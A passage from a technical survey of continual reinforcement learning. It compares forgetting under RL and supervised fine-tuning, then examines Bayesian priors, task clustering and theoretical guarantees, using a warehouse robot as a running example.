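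Their explanation is that RL can change one part of a model's behaviour without disturbing the rest. They illustrate this with a simulation in which bell curves represent the model's behaviour. A model with a single curve has to move it away from the old skill to reach the new one, and in this case RL forgot slightly more than SFT. With two curves, one on the old skill and one spare, RL moved the spare curve and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the old curve to cover the new examples. Large models are probably closer to the second case, but a simulation with two curves cannot establish that.

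Lai and colleagues suggest that RL forgets less because it skips many updates. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model isn't updated on that question, whereas SFT pulls the model towards the reference answer however far it is beyond the model's ability. The REINFORCE result shows that the advantage formula isn't essential. But REINFORCE also makes no update when every reward is zero, so skipping questions that are too hard may still be part of why RL forgets less.

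### A test on a robot model

Vision-language-action models apply the same approach to robots. They take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one of them, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, to pick up a can from any of 100 starting positions in a simulator. They measured forgetting by how well it could still open and close drawers.

SFT used ten successful demonstrations per position, collected from another robot model. In RL, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each round and received a reward only when it succeeded. Both methods improved its handling of the can, but SFT made it worse with drawers, while RL largely preserved that skill.

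This is encouraging for building the warehouse robot on such a model, but the test covered only one new task and one kind of old task. The RL runs also needed 500 attempts per round. A dropped can doesn't matter in a simulator, but with a real robot someone would have to put it back, and some failures would damage the robot or its load.

### "RL Forgets!"

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests made RL look better than it is. The datasets in Lai and colleagues' sequence were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material during pretraining. Skills a model already has are harder to lose. On the science questions, for instance, the model scored 90.5% before further training, and GRPO raised this to only 95.6% at its peak.

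Luo and colleagues' benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks based on datasets released between May and October 2025. The model first interprets medical images, then gives directions for the shortest route through a picture, solves mathematics problems with diagrams, completes visual puzzles and finally reads financial charts. They chose tasks on which the starting model scored low and gave the correct answers a low probability.

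The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on each task just after training on that task and again after training on all five. The loss is the difference in percentage points, and the last two columns give the loss for a smaller and a larger version. Dr.GRPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

| Method | Just after training | At the end | Loss | Loss, 2 billion | Loss, 8 billion |
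|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 10.6 | – | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

RL clearly causes forgetting here. In the worst case, the route task, the model scored 21% before any training, reached 46% with GRPO, and fell to 11% after training on mathematics. General abilities also declined, with the 4-billion-parameter model's average across eleven scores on other benchmarks falling from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 50.9 with GSPO.

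SFT still lost about twice as much as GRPO, so the results are consistent with RL forgetting less, but they contradict the claim that it is immune to forgetting. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT models trained on answers without reasoning, while the RL models reasoned before answering. The table also gives single figures without error margins.

The results may differ from those of 2025 partly because MRCL mostly tests recently learned skills. Chen and colleagues tested abilities from pretraining, which may be more robust than a skill the model learned a few hundred training steps earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, since general abilities also declined in the new experiments.

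Luo and colleagues attribute forgetting to a mismatch in the usual KL penalty. GRPO computes the penalty on questions from the new task, but forgetting depends on how the model answers questions from the old ones. In the warehouse, such a penalty would limit changes in how the robot handles heavy boxes while it practises with them, but would not directly prevent changes in how it handles light ones.

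The distinction is sound, but Luo and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual penalty fails to reduce forgetting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points and raised the final accuracy, and the model still learned almost as much. In the smaller model, it also reduced forgetting, but the model learned so much less that it ended up slightly worse. Luo and colleagues also say that *RL's Razor* attributes RL's advantage partly to this penalty, although the RL runs in that paper's main comparison did not use it.

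The two accounts of KL divergence are compatible. Because tasks share weights, a large change on the new task often comes with a large change on old ones, so it can predict forgetting. But proving that performance on an old task has been preserved requires a measurement on that task.

### A limit on forgetting

Luo and colleagues prove such a limit in four steps. Let π_old be the model just after it learned an old task and π the model after later training. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H the maximum answer length in tokens. Let D be the per-token KL divergence KL(π_old ‖ π), averaged over old-task questions and the old model's partial answers.

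1. For a single question, the expected reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over complete answers. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two models assign to any set of answers. If it is 0.1, the new model can be wrong at most 10 percentage points more often.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the same two distributions.
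3. Averaging over questions preserves the limit, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.
4. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum with one term per token. The KL divergence of a whole answer is therefore the sum of the per-token divergences, or H × D on average.

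Together these steps give

|change in old-task return| ≤ B √(H × D / 2)

If the reward is between 0 and 1 and the KL divergence is 0.0001 per token, the score on answers of 1,000 tokens can fall by at most √0.05 ≈ 0.22. A model that used to score 0.90 on the old task will therefore still score at least 0.68. For 10,000 tokens the limit on the fall is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which guarantees a score of only 0.19. At 20,000 tokens the limit reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

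The divergence would have to stay below about 0.0000024 per token to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 with 2,048 tokens, the longest answers allowed in training on MRCL. The actual loss may be far smaller than the limit, because the inequality allows for the possibility that any change in wording could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while most rewording doesn't affect the answer.

The same derivation works for a robot if we replace tokens with actions and B with the range of possible total rewards. The physics of the load and floor affects both policies equally, so it cancels out of the ratio in step 4. A robot that makes 10,000 decisions in a shift, with a divergence of 0.0001 per decision, has the same limit of 0.71 times the range of its total reward. If someone waxes the floor between the two measurements, the physics no longer cancels and the limit does not apply.

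The limit needs no assumption about where the tasks come from, which is unusual for a guarantee in lifelong learning. But it covers only old tasks on which someone has measured the KL divergence, and it gives no information about the next task.

### Continual Policy Optimization

Developers often can't keep questions from old tasks because of privacy or cost. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) therefore tries to keep the KL divergence on old tasks small without using any old data. It adds a penalty to an ordinary RL algorithm, GSPO in these experiments, and works in three steps.

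1. When a task ends, it records how far each weight moved during that task.
2. In each block of weights, it adds those that moved most to a protected set. The share is 2.5% per task in the two larger models and 10% in the smallest.
3. During the next task, it minimises

L_RL(θ) + (λ/n) Σ |θ_i − θ_old,i|

where L_RL is the ordinary RL loss, the sum covers the n protected weights, and θ_old holds their values at the end of the previous task. The method has to store those values and one bit per weight to mark the protected set, and it needs a signal when a task ends.

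EWC uses squared differences instead of absolute ones. The pull of a squared penalty weakens as a weight approaches its old value, so many weights settle a small distance away, and these small changes can add up. An absolute penalty pulls with constant force, so weights that training pushes only weakly tend to stay at their old values. Replacing absolute differences with squared ones lowered the final accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 67.3% to 57.4%. Protecting a random set of the same number of weights gave 56.2%, hardly better than the 55.9% of GSPO alone, so how far a weight has moved seems to be useful information.

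CPO is derived from the limit on forgetting, but its approximations mean that the limit is not guaranteed to hold for CPO itself. It approximates the old-task KL divergence with a quadratic formula, much as EWC approximates the old loss. The formula is accurate only near the old weights and ignores how weights interact. CPO then uses how far each weight moved in the past to guess which Fisher values are large.

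The last approximation is the most doubtful. Luo and colleagues prove that the expected squared movement of a weight is proportional to its Fisher value times a factor that depends on how consistently the reward pushes the weight in one direction. Ranking weights by movement is reliable only if this factor does not vary too much between weights. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. AdamW scales the gradients in a way that removes much of the difference in movement that the ranking relies on.

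A further theorem is meant to account for these errors. It bounds forgetting based on how far the protected and unprotected weights each move, how much Fisher information the protected set fails to cover, and the error in the quadratic formula. It allows for interactions between weights and for variation in the extra factor. But calculating the bound requires the Fisher values that CPO was designed to avoid computing, and the estimate of how much Fisher information the protected set covers still assumes plain gradient descent.

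The case for CPO is therefore mainly experimental. It worked well in the two larger models. In the smallest, it lost 11.5 points, about as much as GRPO, but still had the highest final accuracy. Five tasks are too few to show whether the growing set of protected weights eventually makes learning difficult. If each task protects 10% of the weights and the sets do not overlap, ten tasks could cover every weight.

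Luo and colleagues measured the old-task KL divergence directly, and it was much lower with CPO than with GSPO. This required questions from the old tasks, and an operator who has kept such questions can calculate the limit for any training method. If the operator can also grade the answers, retesting the model on the questions gives a more direct estimate of what it has forgotten.

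## What do hierarchical Bayesian models assume, and what do they promise?

Hierarchical Bayesian models support claims about the next task by assuming that tasks come from a probability distribution. The agent estimates this distribution from the tasks it has done and uses the estimate as its prior for each new task.

### Two levels of learning

Suppose the warehouse robot makes a tight turn successfully with a probability θ that depends on the day's load and floor. The model has two levels:

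- Each day's θ comes from a distribution P(θ | Ψ), where the numbers Ψ set the shape of the distribution and stay the same for the robot's whole life.
- Each attempt at the turn on that day succeeds with probability θ.

Over many days the robot learns Ψ. Within a day it learns θ, with the distribution from earlier days as its prior:

P(θ | today's data) ∝ P(today's data | θ) × P(θ | earlier days)

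The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a chance of success. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and acts like a record of a successes and b failures, so after s new successes and f new failures it becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). If the success rates of past days averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.065, the matching distribution is Beta(18, 2).

Today the robot succeeds in three turns out of five. The posterior is Beta(21, 4), so the estimate is 21/25 = 0.84. A robot with no past experience might start from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which makes every θ equally likely, and its estimate would be 4/7 ≈ 0.57. If today resembles earlier days, 0.84 is the better estimate, because the two failures are more likely due to chance than to a bad floor.

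If each day's θ comes from Beta(18, 2), then the true success chance will average 0.84 over all the days that begin with three successes in five attempts. This basic guarantee of a hierarchical Bayesian model applies to an average over days and depends on the prior being right.

The spread between days matters as much as the mean. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, calls it naive to treat all observations as coming from a single model. Suppose the robot tried the turn 100 times on each of 20 days, succeeded 1,800 times in total and pooled the results. Starting from a flat prior, its posterior would be Beta(1801, 201), with a standard deviation of 0.007. This standard deviation measures uncertainty about the average success rate, but the rates on individual days vary about ten times as much. If the robot used the pooled result as its prior, three successes in five more attempts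 would leave its estimate at 0.90.

### Choosing actions by sampling

The agent still needs a way to choose actions given its posterior. In principle, it could treat the unknown θ as a hidden part of the state and plan while accounting for how each action would change its knowledge. This turns learning an unknown MDP into planning in a partially observable one, which is very hard in large problems.

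Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a substitute that needs little computation. The agent draws one value of the unknowns from its posterior, acts as if that value were true, updates the posterior and draws again. Suppose the robot can choose between a route with the posterior Beta(21, 4) and an untried route with a flat prior. The value it draws for the untried route is higher with probability 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, so the robot explores that route about one time in six. It explores less as evidence accumulates, without anyone setting a schedule.

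### Hidden parameters

In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) propose that a few unobserved numbers, such as the length of a bat or the amount of liquid in a cup, account for all the differences between related tasks. In a hidden-parameter MDP, the transition function is p(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ stands for these numbers and each task's θ is drawn from a common prior. Once θ is known, the task is an ordinary MDP.

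They assume that θ stays fixed during a task and that the agent knows when a new task begins. Their model predicts the change in each component of the state as a sum:

change = f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s) + … + noise

Here f₁ is the average behaviour over all tasks, the other functions describe how hidden factors alter it, and the weights w set how strongly each factor applies in the current task. For the warehouse robot, one factor might correspond to load and another to friction. Nobody has to supply the equations of motion or the number of factors. The functions have a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. On/off switches determine which factors affect each component of the state under each action.

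The agent learns the functions and switches from a large batch of past data. On a new task it adjusts only the weights, which is fast. Suppose one weight has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its function has the value 0.5 in the present state, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot then gains 0.2 m/s less speed than average. The precision (one over the variance) rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5²/0.1² = 26. The new mean is (0.5 × −0.2/0.1²)/26 ≈ −0.38, and the standard deviation falls to 0.20, so one observation has removed most of the uncertainty about the weight. This slightly understates the remaining uncertainty, because Doshi-Velez and Konidaris treat the learned functions as exact when they update the weights.

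They tested the predictions on a pole balanced on a cart, with 25 combinations of pole mass and length. The model learned its functions from seven of these combinations and then received 50 observations from each of the 25. Its squared error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity was about a sixth that of a model that pooled the old data, and a fifteenth that of a model that used only the 50 new observations. Pooling predicted changes in position and angle about as well, since these depend only on the current velocities. The test provides little evidence about control, because the same policy balances all of these poles.

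The model assumes that θ stays fixed, so it adapts slowly if someone waxes the floor during a shift. After 1,000 observations like the one above, the precision is about 25,000, and each new observation moves the estimate only about a thousandth of the way to the new value. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which studies two-agent problems, adds a transition function for the hidden parameter so that it can change within an episode. Old evidence can then lose weight over time, but the agent needs a reasonable idea of how the parameter changes.

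### Clusters of tasks

Tasks may also come in distinct kinds, such as rigid boxes and barrels of sloshing liquid. Wilson, Fern and colleagues (2007), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, add a level to the model to represent these kinds. Each MDP belongs to a class, and each class has its own distribution over MDP parameters. The agent learns the classes and how many there are, which gives it an informed prior for model-based Bayesian learning on the next MDP.

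The number of classes can stay open because the model is a Dirichlet process mixture. After n tasks, and before any data from the next one, the probabilities are

- n_k/(n + α) for an existing cluster that holds n_k tasks,
- α/(n + α) for a new cluster.

The constant α sets how readily new clusters appear. If α = 1 and the agent has seen 15 box tasks and 5 barrel tasks, the next task is a box task with probability 15/21, a barrel task with probability 5/21 and something new with probability 1/21. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process because it resembles customers who tend to join fuller tables. The agent then multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the new data under that cluster.

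The rule is flexible, but it still assumes something about how often new kinds of task appear. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters is between three and four after 20 tasks, and only seven or eight after 1,000. A warehouse that takes on a new kind of product every month would not fit this pattern.

Experimental results are mixed. In a follow-up, *Transfer Learning in Sequential Decision Problems*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) report that the hierarchical approach sped up learning in a maze with coloured cells and in a complex real-time strategy game when the tasks were hierarchically related. *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which proposes a competing algorithm, tested the 2007 method on 150 tasks, each drawn with equal probability from three MDPs, and gave the method the maximum number of MDPs. The MDPs it learned looked like mixtures of the true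 ones. Such a mixture can be wrong about every task. If the robot drifts left on one floor and right on another, a mixture of the two predicts an even chance of either.

The clusters also depend on which properties of the tasks the model compares. *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013) applied the infinite mixture to 50 tasks spread uniformly over a square of possible parameters. The mixture grouped the tasks by those parameters. Tasks with quite different parameters can have the same best policy, so a cluster need not be a real kind of task.

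### When the next task is unlike the old ones

The same prior that made five trials so informative can also mislead the robot. Suppose today's true chance of a successful turn is 0.2. After n trials at the expected rate, the estimate from Beta(18, 2) is

(18 + 0.2n)/(20 + n)

From the Beta(18, 2) prior, the estimate reaches 0.3 only at n = 120, after the robot has failed 96 turns. From the flat prior, it takes 4 trials, and from the pooled prior, Beta(1801, 201), it would take about 12,000. Bayes' rule has worked correctly in all three cases. Under Beta(18, 2), the probability that θ is below 0.3 is about five in a billion, so the robot needs a lot of evidence before it abandons the values it knows.

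A simple remedy is to give the past less weight. Dividing both numbers by four gives Beta(4.5, 0.5), which has the same mean, but the estimate now falls to 0.3 after only 30 trials. The drawback is that the estimate is less accurate on ordinary days.

A mixture gives up much less. Under the Dirichlet process rule, today has a 20/21 probability of belonging to the old cluster, whose prior is Beta(18, 2), and a 1/21 probability of belonging to a new cluster with a flat prior. If the robot then succeeds in two turns out of ten, that is almost 1,200 times as probable under the new cluster as under the old one. The probability of a new cluster rises from 5% to 98%, and the estimate falls to 0.26. The table compares the estimates after an ordinary start to the day and after a bad one.

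| Prior | After 3 successes in 5 | After 2 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(18, 2) | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Beta(4.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Flat | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Mixture of Beta(18, 2) and flat | 0.81 | 0.26 |

The mixture stays close to the better of the two simple priors in both cases, but it needs more trials to detect a new cluster as the robot encounters more tasks. After 1,000 ordinary tasks, the same ten trials would raise the probability of a new cluster only to 54%.

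Opening a new cluster is easy when the cluster contains one unknown number, but a new neural network has to learn far more. In *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models*, Wang, Chen and Dong (2022) give each cluster its own actor and critic, and start new clusters from weights already trained in simulators with randomly varied conditions. They call this a robust prior, meaning a good starting point for the weights rather than a wide probability distribution.

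For each new batch of experience, the method estimates the probability that each cluster produced it, then updates the clusters' networks accordingly. The agent therefore doesn't need task labels or a signal that the task has changed, and it keeps no data from old tasks. However, the probabilities are based on a rough measure of fit, which is how closely each critic's estimates match its own targets. Those targets include the critic's estimates of later rewards, so a critic can match them closely even when its estimates are wrong.

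The method also assumes a fixed noise level, which can matter much more than α. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 observations, a cluster whose mean squared error is only 0.1 lower becomes e⁵⁰ times as probable. A prior probability of 1/21 has almost no influence against a factor that large, so the decision to open a cluster depends mainly on the networks' errors and the chosen noise level.

### Theorems about wrong priors

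A traditional defence of Bayesian methods is that the prior needs only a "grain of truth". If it gives the true task any positive probability, a Bayesian agent with enough time will usually learn to act optimally. A probability of five in a billion meets this condition, but the robot would then need 120 trials, which may be more than it gets in a day.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit for short tasks. An agent makes H choices per task among actions with unknown average rewards, and these averages differ by at most B. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true distribution of tasks and the agent's prior. Then posterior sampling with the wrong prior and posterior sampling with the right one differ in expected total reward by at most

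2H²εB

The proof starts from the difference between the two posteriors, which is at most 2ε on average at any step. The probabilities of the next action therefore differ by no more than 2ε. Over H steps, the probability that the sequence of events differs is at most 2Hε, and a different sequence can reduce the total reward by at most HB. If the agent bases each choice on k posterior samples instead of one, the bound on the lost reward is k times as large.

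With ten choices and B = 1, the limit is 200ε. Suppose one day in twenty has a polished floor and the robot's prior leaves such days out. Then ε is 0.05, and the limit on the loss is 10 points. The agent can't lose more than 10 points anyway, so the bound is vacuous here, even though the polished days themselves can contribute at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points to the average loss. But no general theorem could do much better. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors, with many more actions than choices, for which the loss is about H²ε/2, a quarter of the limit.

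They also ask how many tasks it takes to learn a good prior. If each action either succeeds or fails and its success chance has its own Beta distribution, it is enough to have

T ≥ C A² ln(A/δ)/ε²

tasks, where A is the number of actions, 1 − δ is the probability that the learned prior is within ε of the true one, and C depends on the true distributions. To limit the loss to 1 point out of 10, ε has to be 0.005. With four actions and δ = 0.05, that takes 2.8 million × C tasks. The agent must also try the same action at least twice within a task. With one trial per task, a world where every θ is 0.5 looks exactly like one where half of them are 0 and half are 1.

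Simulations were more encouraging. In a problem with six actions and ten choices per task, an agent that had learned the means and correlations of the rewards over 5,000 tasks performed about as well as one given the correct prior from the start. The performance of an agent that learned only the means levelled off much lower. But at one task a day, 5,000 tasks would take nearly 14 years, so the warehouse robot would also need data from a fleet or a simulator.

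The limit applies almost unchanged to partially observable problems, which include hidden-parameter MDPs. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that learning the prior may be much harder in these problems.

### BLRL and its prior-mass radius

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration*, prove a result specifically for lifelong learning. Their algorithm for finite MDPs, BLRL, keeps a "world-model" posterior based on all tasks and a separate posterior for the current one. On each new task it works as follows:

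1. It copies the world-model posterior as the prior for the task.
2. It samples several complete MDPs, five in the experiments. For a state and action that it has tried often enough, the sample comes from the task's posterior, and otherwise from the world model.
3. It merges the samples into one MDP in which the agent may pick, in every state, the most favourable of the sampled outcomes. This optimism makes the agent explore.
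4. It finds the best policy for the merged MDP and follows it until another pair of state and action has enough data, then samples again.

Steps 2 to 4 adapt BOSS, an earlier algorithm for single tasks. In a test with 300 simulated houses, where the agent had to find an object in one of four rooms, BLRL learned which rooms usually hold which objects. It then adapted to new houses faster than BOSS did with a fixed prior.

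The theory links the speed of learning to the quality of the prior, measured by the prior-mass radius d. This is the smallest number for which the prior gives a probability of at least e^(−d) to models within a KL divergence of d from the true model. A radius of 0.7 means that about half of the prior probability lies within 0.7 of the true model. The radius shrinks as the prior concentrates around the true model.

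A lemma then states how often the agent must observe the outcome of one action in one state. The aim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior gives a probability of at least 1 − ρ to models within ε of the truth. Here the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between outcome probabilities. The required number grows no faster than

(d + ln(1/ρ))/(ε²δ − d)

The result is meaningful only if the denominator is positive. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires a radius smaller than ε²δ = 0.0005. The prior must then give more than 99.95% of its probability to models within a KL divergence of 0.0005 from the truth. By Pinsker's inequality, these models are within 0.032 of the truth in the lemma's own distance, about a third of the target of 0.1. The lemma therefore gives the amount of data the agent needs only if the prior already meets the target with a probability of more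 than 99.95%, and the data can only improve on that figure.

On a day when the true chance is exactly 0.9, the centre of the robot's Beta(18, 2) prior, the radius is about 0.083, more than 160 times too large. To meet the lemma's condition, the prior would have to be about as narrow as it would be after 12,000 trials at that chance. The lemma also omits constant factors, and with those from the preceding proposition restored, the radius must be 32 times smaller still.

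The requirement becomes much stricter for a whole task. The main result says that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent is close to optimal in all but

S²A²d/(δε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, for S states and A actions. Its proof applies the lemma with ε(1 − γ)² in place of ε and δ/(SA) in place of δ. With 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the radius would have to be below 8 × 10⁻¹².

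Fu and colleagues conclude that the required experience falls in proportion to d, but this doesn't follow from the lemma. As d approaches zero, the lemma's figure approaches ln(1/ρ)/(ε²δ) rather than zero. One could treat ln(1/ρ) as a factor that multiplies d only if d were not small, but the lemma requires d to be tiny.

An ordinary prior can still be useful, since learning can go well even when an upper limit does not apply. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin, asking how many flips it takes until a sample from the posterior has a 70% probability of being within 0.1 of the true chance of heads. It takes 40 flips with the well-centred prior Beta(5, 5) and 78 with a prior that counts as ten heads and no tails. By a normal approximation, a flat prior would take a little over 50. The right prior therefore takes about a dozen fewer flips than a flat one, and a thoroughly wrong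 prior takes about 25 more. The lemma does not cover even the best of these cases, because the radius of Beta(5, 5) is about 0.12, while the lemma's limit on the radius is 0.012 for a distance of 0.2 between the outcome probabilities and δ = 0.3.

The derivation also has a flawed step, which equates the probability of the data averaged over the prior with their true probability. For example, a fair coin lands heads twice in a row with probability 1/4, but averaging over a flat prior on the coin's bias gives 1/3. The error seems harmless, because a standard result about Bayesian posteriors leads to the same conclusion without this step.

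The other matters more for the method. The formula for updating the world model multiplies in each task's data as if one set of parameters had produced all of them. Taken literally, the formula pools the tasks in the same way that gave the robot Beta(1801, 201), and with more tasks it would converge to a single compromise model rather than to a distribution over tasks. The accompanying diagram of BLRL does have separate parameters for that distribution, as a hierarchical model should.

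### Bayesian neural networks in place of exact posteriors

BLRL stores probabilities for every state and action, which is impossible when states are continuous. VBLRL, the version that Fu and colleagues built for simulated robots, replaces the exact posteriors with Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. Drawing a value for every weight produces an ordinary network that predicts the next state and reward. Networks drawn this way tend to agree where data are plentiful, and their disagreement elsewhere measures the agent's uncertainty.

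Training chooses the means and variances that minimise

KL(q ‖ prior) − average log-probability of the data under networks drawn from q

where q is the distribution over weights. One network serves as the world model and trains on stored data from all tasks. Each new task gets a copy, which then trains only on that task's data.

To choose an action, the agent proposes 500 sequences of future actions, usually 20 or 30 steps long. It predicts their results with networks drawn from the task's distribution, keeps the best 50 and proposes new sequences similar to those. After several rounds it carries out the first action and plans again.

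When the agent returns to an old task, it samples predictions from both the task's own model and the world model, and for each prediction it uses the model whose samples vary less. VBLRL can therefore achieve positive backward transfer, because what the agent learns from later tasks can supply knowledge it lacked about earlier ones. The agent has to know which task it faces. For a network with a million weights, the models for ten tasks plus the world model take up 22 million numbers, in addition to the stored data.

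VBLRL often outscored LPG-FTW and EWC in tests on simulated walkers and robot arms, but the theorem for BLRL does not carry over, for several reasons:

- The bound grows with the square of the number of states, so it is infinite for continuous ones.
- The proof concerns exact posteriors, whereas VBLRL treats all weights as independent. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, an exact posterior contains the information that one must fall when the other rises. Independent Gaussians cannot express this.
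- The radius can never be smaller than the KL divergence between the true dynamics and the closest model that the network can represent. If that is 0.01, no amount of experience with other tasks will bring the radius below 0.0005.
- BOSS's proof needs an optimistic merged MDP and an exact solution to it. VBLRL averages its predictions over the sampled networks and searches for good actions over a short horizon.

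The experiments also balance prior and data differently from the training formula, giving the KL term a weight of 0.0001 instead of 1. If the program averages the log-probability over observations, as is common, that weight matches Bayes' rule for exactly 10,000 observations. The agent collects that many on one task with the simulated cheetah, but the world model is trained on data from 40 such tasks.

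Fu and colleagues present the theorem as an analysis of the finite case and as motivation for VBLRL, and do not claim that it covers the neural version. It is also unclear from their experiments how much the Bayesian part contributes. When a robot arm had to reach different goals, a Bayesian network for the current task adapted faster than an ordinary one. For two other simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, they report that an ordinary network also worked well, as long as the world model remained Bayesian. In those cases, the gain may come less from tracking uncertainty about the new task than from starting the network with good weights.

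## What can be proved when tasks share a known structure?

Guarantees that depend on a prior lose their value when the prior is far from the truth. We can also get guarantees by assuming that tasks resemble each other in a specific way. The warehouse's operator may know that floors come in three kinds, that no two days differ by much, or that only the delivery points change. Each assumption supports a different theorem.

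### A few kinds of task, separated by a gap

In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Emma Brunskill and Lihong Li assume that every task is one of C possible MDPs, drawn independently each time. Any two of the MDPs differ by more than a known gap Γ in at least one state and action. The gap is the distance between their lists of outcome probabilities and average rewards. The agent knows an upper limit on C, but not the MDPs themselves or which one it currently faces. It works in three steps:

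1. It learns the early tasks from scratch with E³, a standard algorithm that explores until it knows the environment well enough and then exploits what it knows.
2. It groups the tasks whose estimated models nearly agree, and pools the data within each group.
3. On each later task, it compares every group's predictions with what happens and discards the groups that predict badly. When one group is left, it uses all of that group's data.

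The gap determines how long the third step takes. Suppose a tight turn succeeds half the time on today's floor, while a rival model predicts 60%. If the robot scores both models by their squared errors, the wrong model's error is larger by an average of 0.01 per turn, the square of the gap, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After n turns, the wrong model is behind by about 0.01n, give or take about 0.1√n from chance. These two amounts are equal at 100 turns. At 400 turns the lead is twice the chance variation, and the robot would choose the wrong model about 2% of the time. With a gap of 0.01, the same reliability takes 40,000 turns. In general, for a gap of Γ, the robot can reliably tell the models apart once n is well above 1/Γ².

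No other method of comparison avoids this. The KL divergence between the two models is about 0.02 per turn, or 0.5 over 25 turns. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions over 25 turns is then at most about 0.5. If the two floors are equally likely, any rule for telling them apart is therefore wrong at least about a quarter of the time. Brunskill and Li prove only that on the order of 1/Γ² observations are enough, but this standard argument shows that that many are also necessary.

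The agent doesn't know in advance which state and action will reveal the difference, so the theorem requires each task to last about DSA/Γ² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here D is the average number of steps that suffices to get from any state to any other. With 100 states, 4 actions, D = 20 and Γ = 0.1, this comes to 800,000 steps.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value in all but a limited number of steps. For each task after the grouping, the limit is

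[NV²C/(ε²(1 − γ)²) + DC²/Γ²] × V/(ε(1 − γ))

where N is the largest number of states that can follow an action and V is the highest possible value. Learning from scratch puts SA in place of C and has no DC²/Γ², which is the cost of identifying the task. Take N = 2, V = 20, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and three kinds of task. The limit falls from 51 billion steps to about 390 million, a reduction by a factor of 130. However, 390 million steps take over 12 years at one decision per second. On any shorter task, the agent could act badly the whole time without contradicting the theorem.

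The agent also has to meet every kind of task before it forms the groups. If each kind has a probability of at least p, ln(C/δ)/p tasks are enough. With δ = 0.05, that is 13 tasks for three equally likely kinds, but about 410 if one of the three appears on only 1% of days. But the algorithm never does much worse than E³ alone, because E³ still controls its exploration.

In the test with three MDPs described earlier, this algorithm did worse than the Bayesian one during the first 13 tasks but earned significantly more reward over all 150. It treated an action as known after five tries, far fewer than the theorem requires.

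### Tasks that lie close together

A floor that slowly wears smooth passes through every degree of friction, so there is no gap between one task and the next. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, rely on closeness instead. They compare a new task with an old one at each state and action:

D(s, a) = |R − R̄| + γ Σ V̄(s′) |T(s′) − T̄(s′)|

R and T are the new task's expected reward and transition probabilities, and bars mark the old task's. V̄(s′) is the value of the next state in the old task, so a change in the probability of reaching a state matters more if that state is valuable.

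Let Q be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The theorem limits how much Q can differ between the two tasks:

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)| ≤ d(s, a), where d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′) max d(s′, a′)

This makes Q a Lipschitz function of the task, meaning that Q differs between two tasks by at most a constant times the distance between them. The proof splits the difference in Q into the immediate difference, which D bounds, and the difference in value from the next state onwards. The second part is the same quantity one step later, discounted by γ, so repeating the argument adds up all the future differences.

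If D is at most 0.1 everywhere and γ is 0.95, the differences add up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. A left turn that was worth 6 yesterday is then worth at most 8 today. RMax, the algorithm that Lecarpentier and colleagues extend, assumes that an action has the highest possible value, here 20, until the agent has tried it often enough. Capping the left turn's value at 8 instead lets the robot ignore that turn if it already knows a route worth 10.

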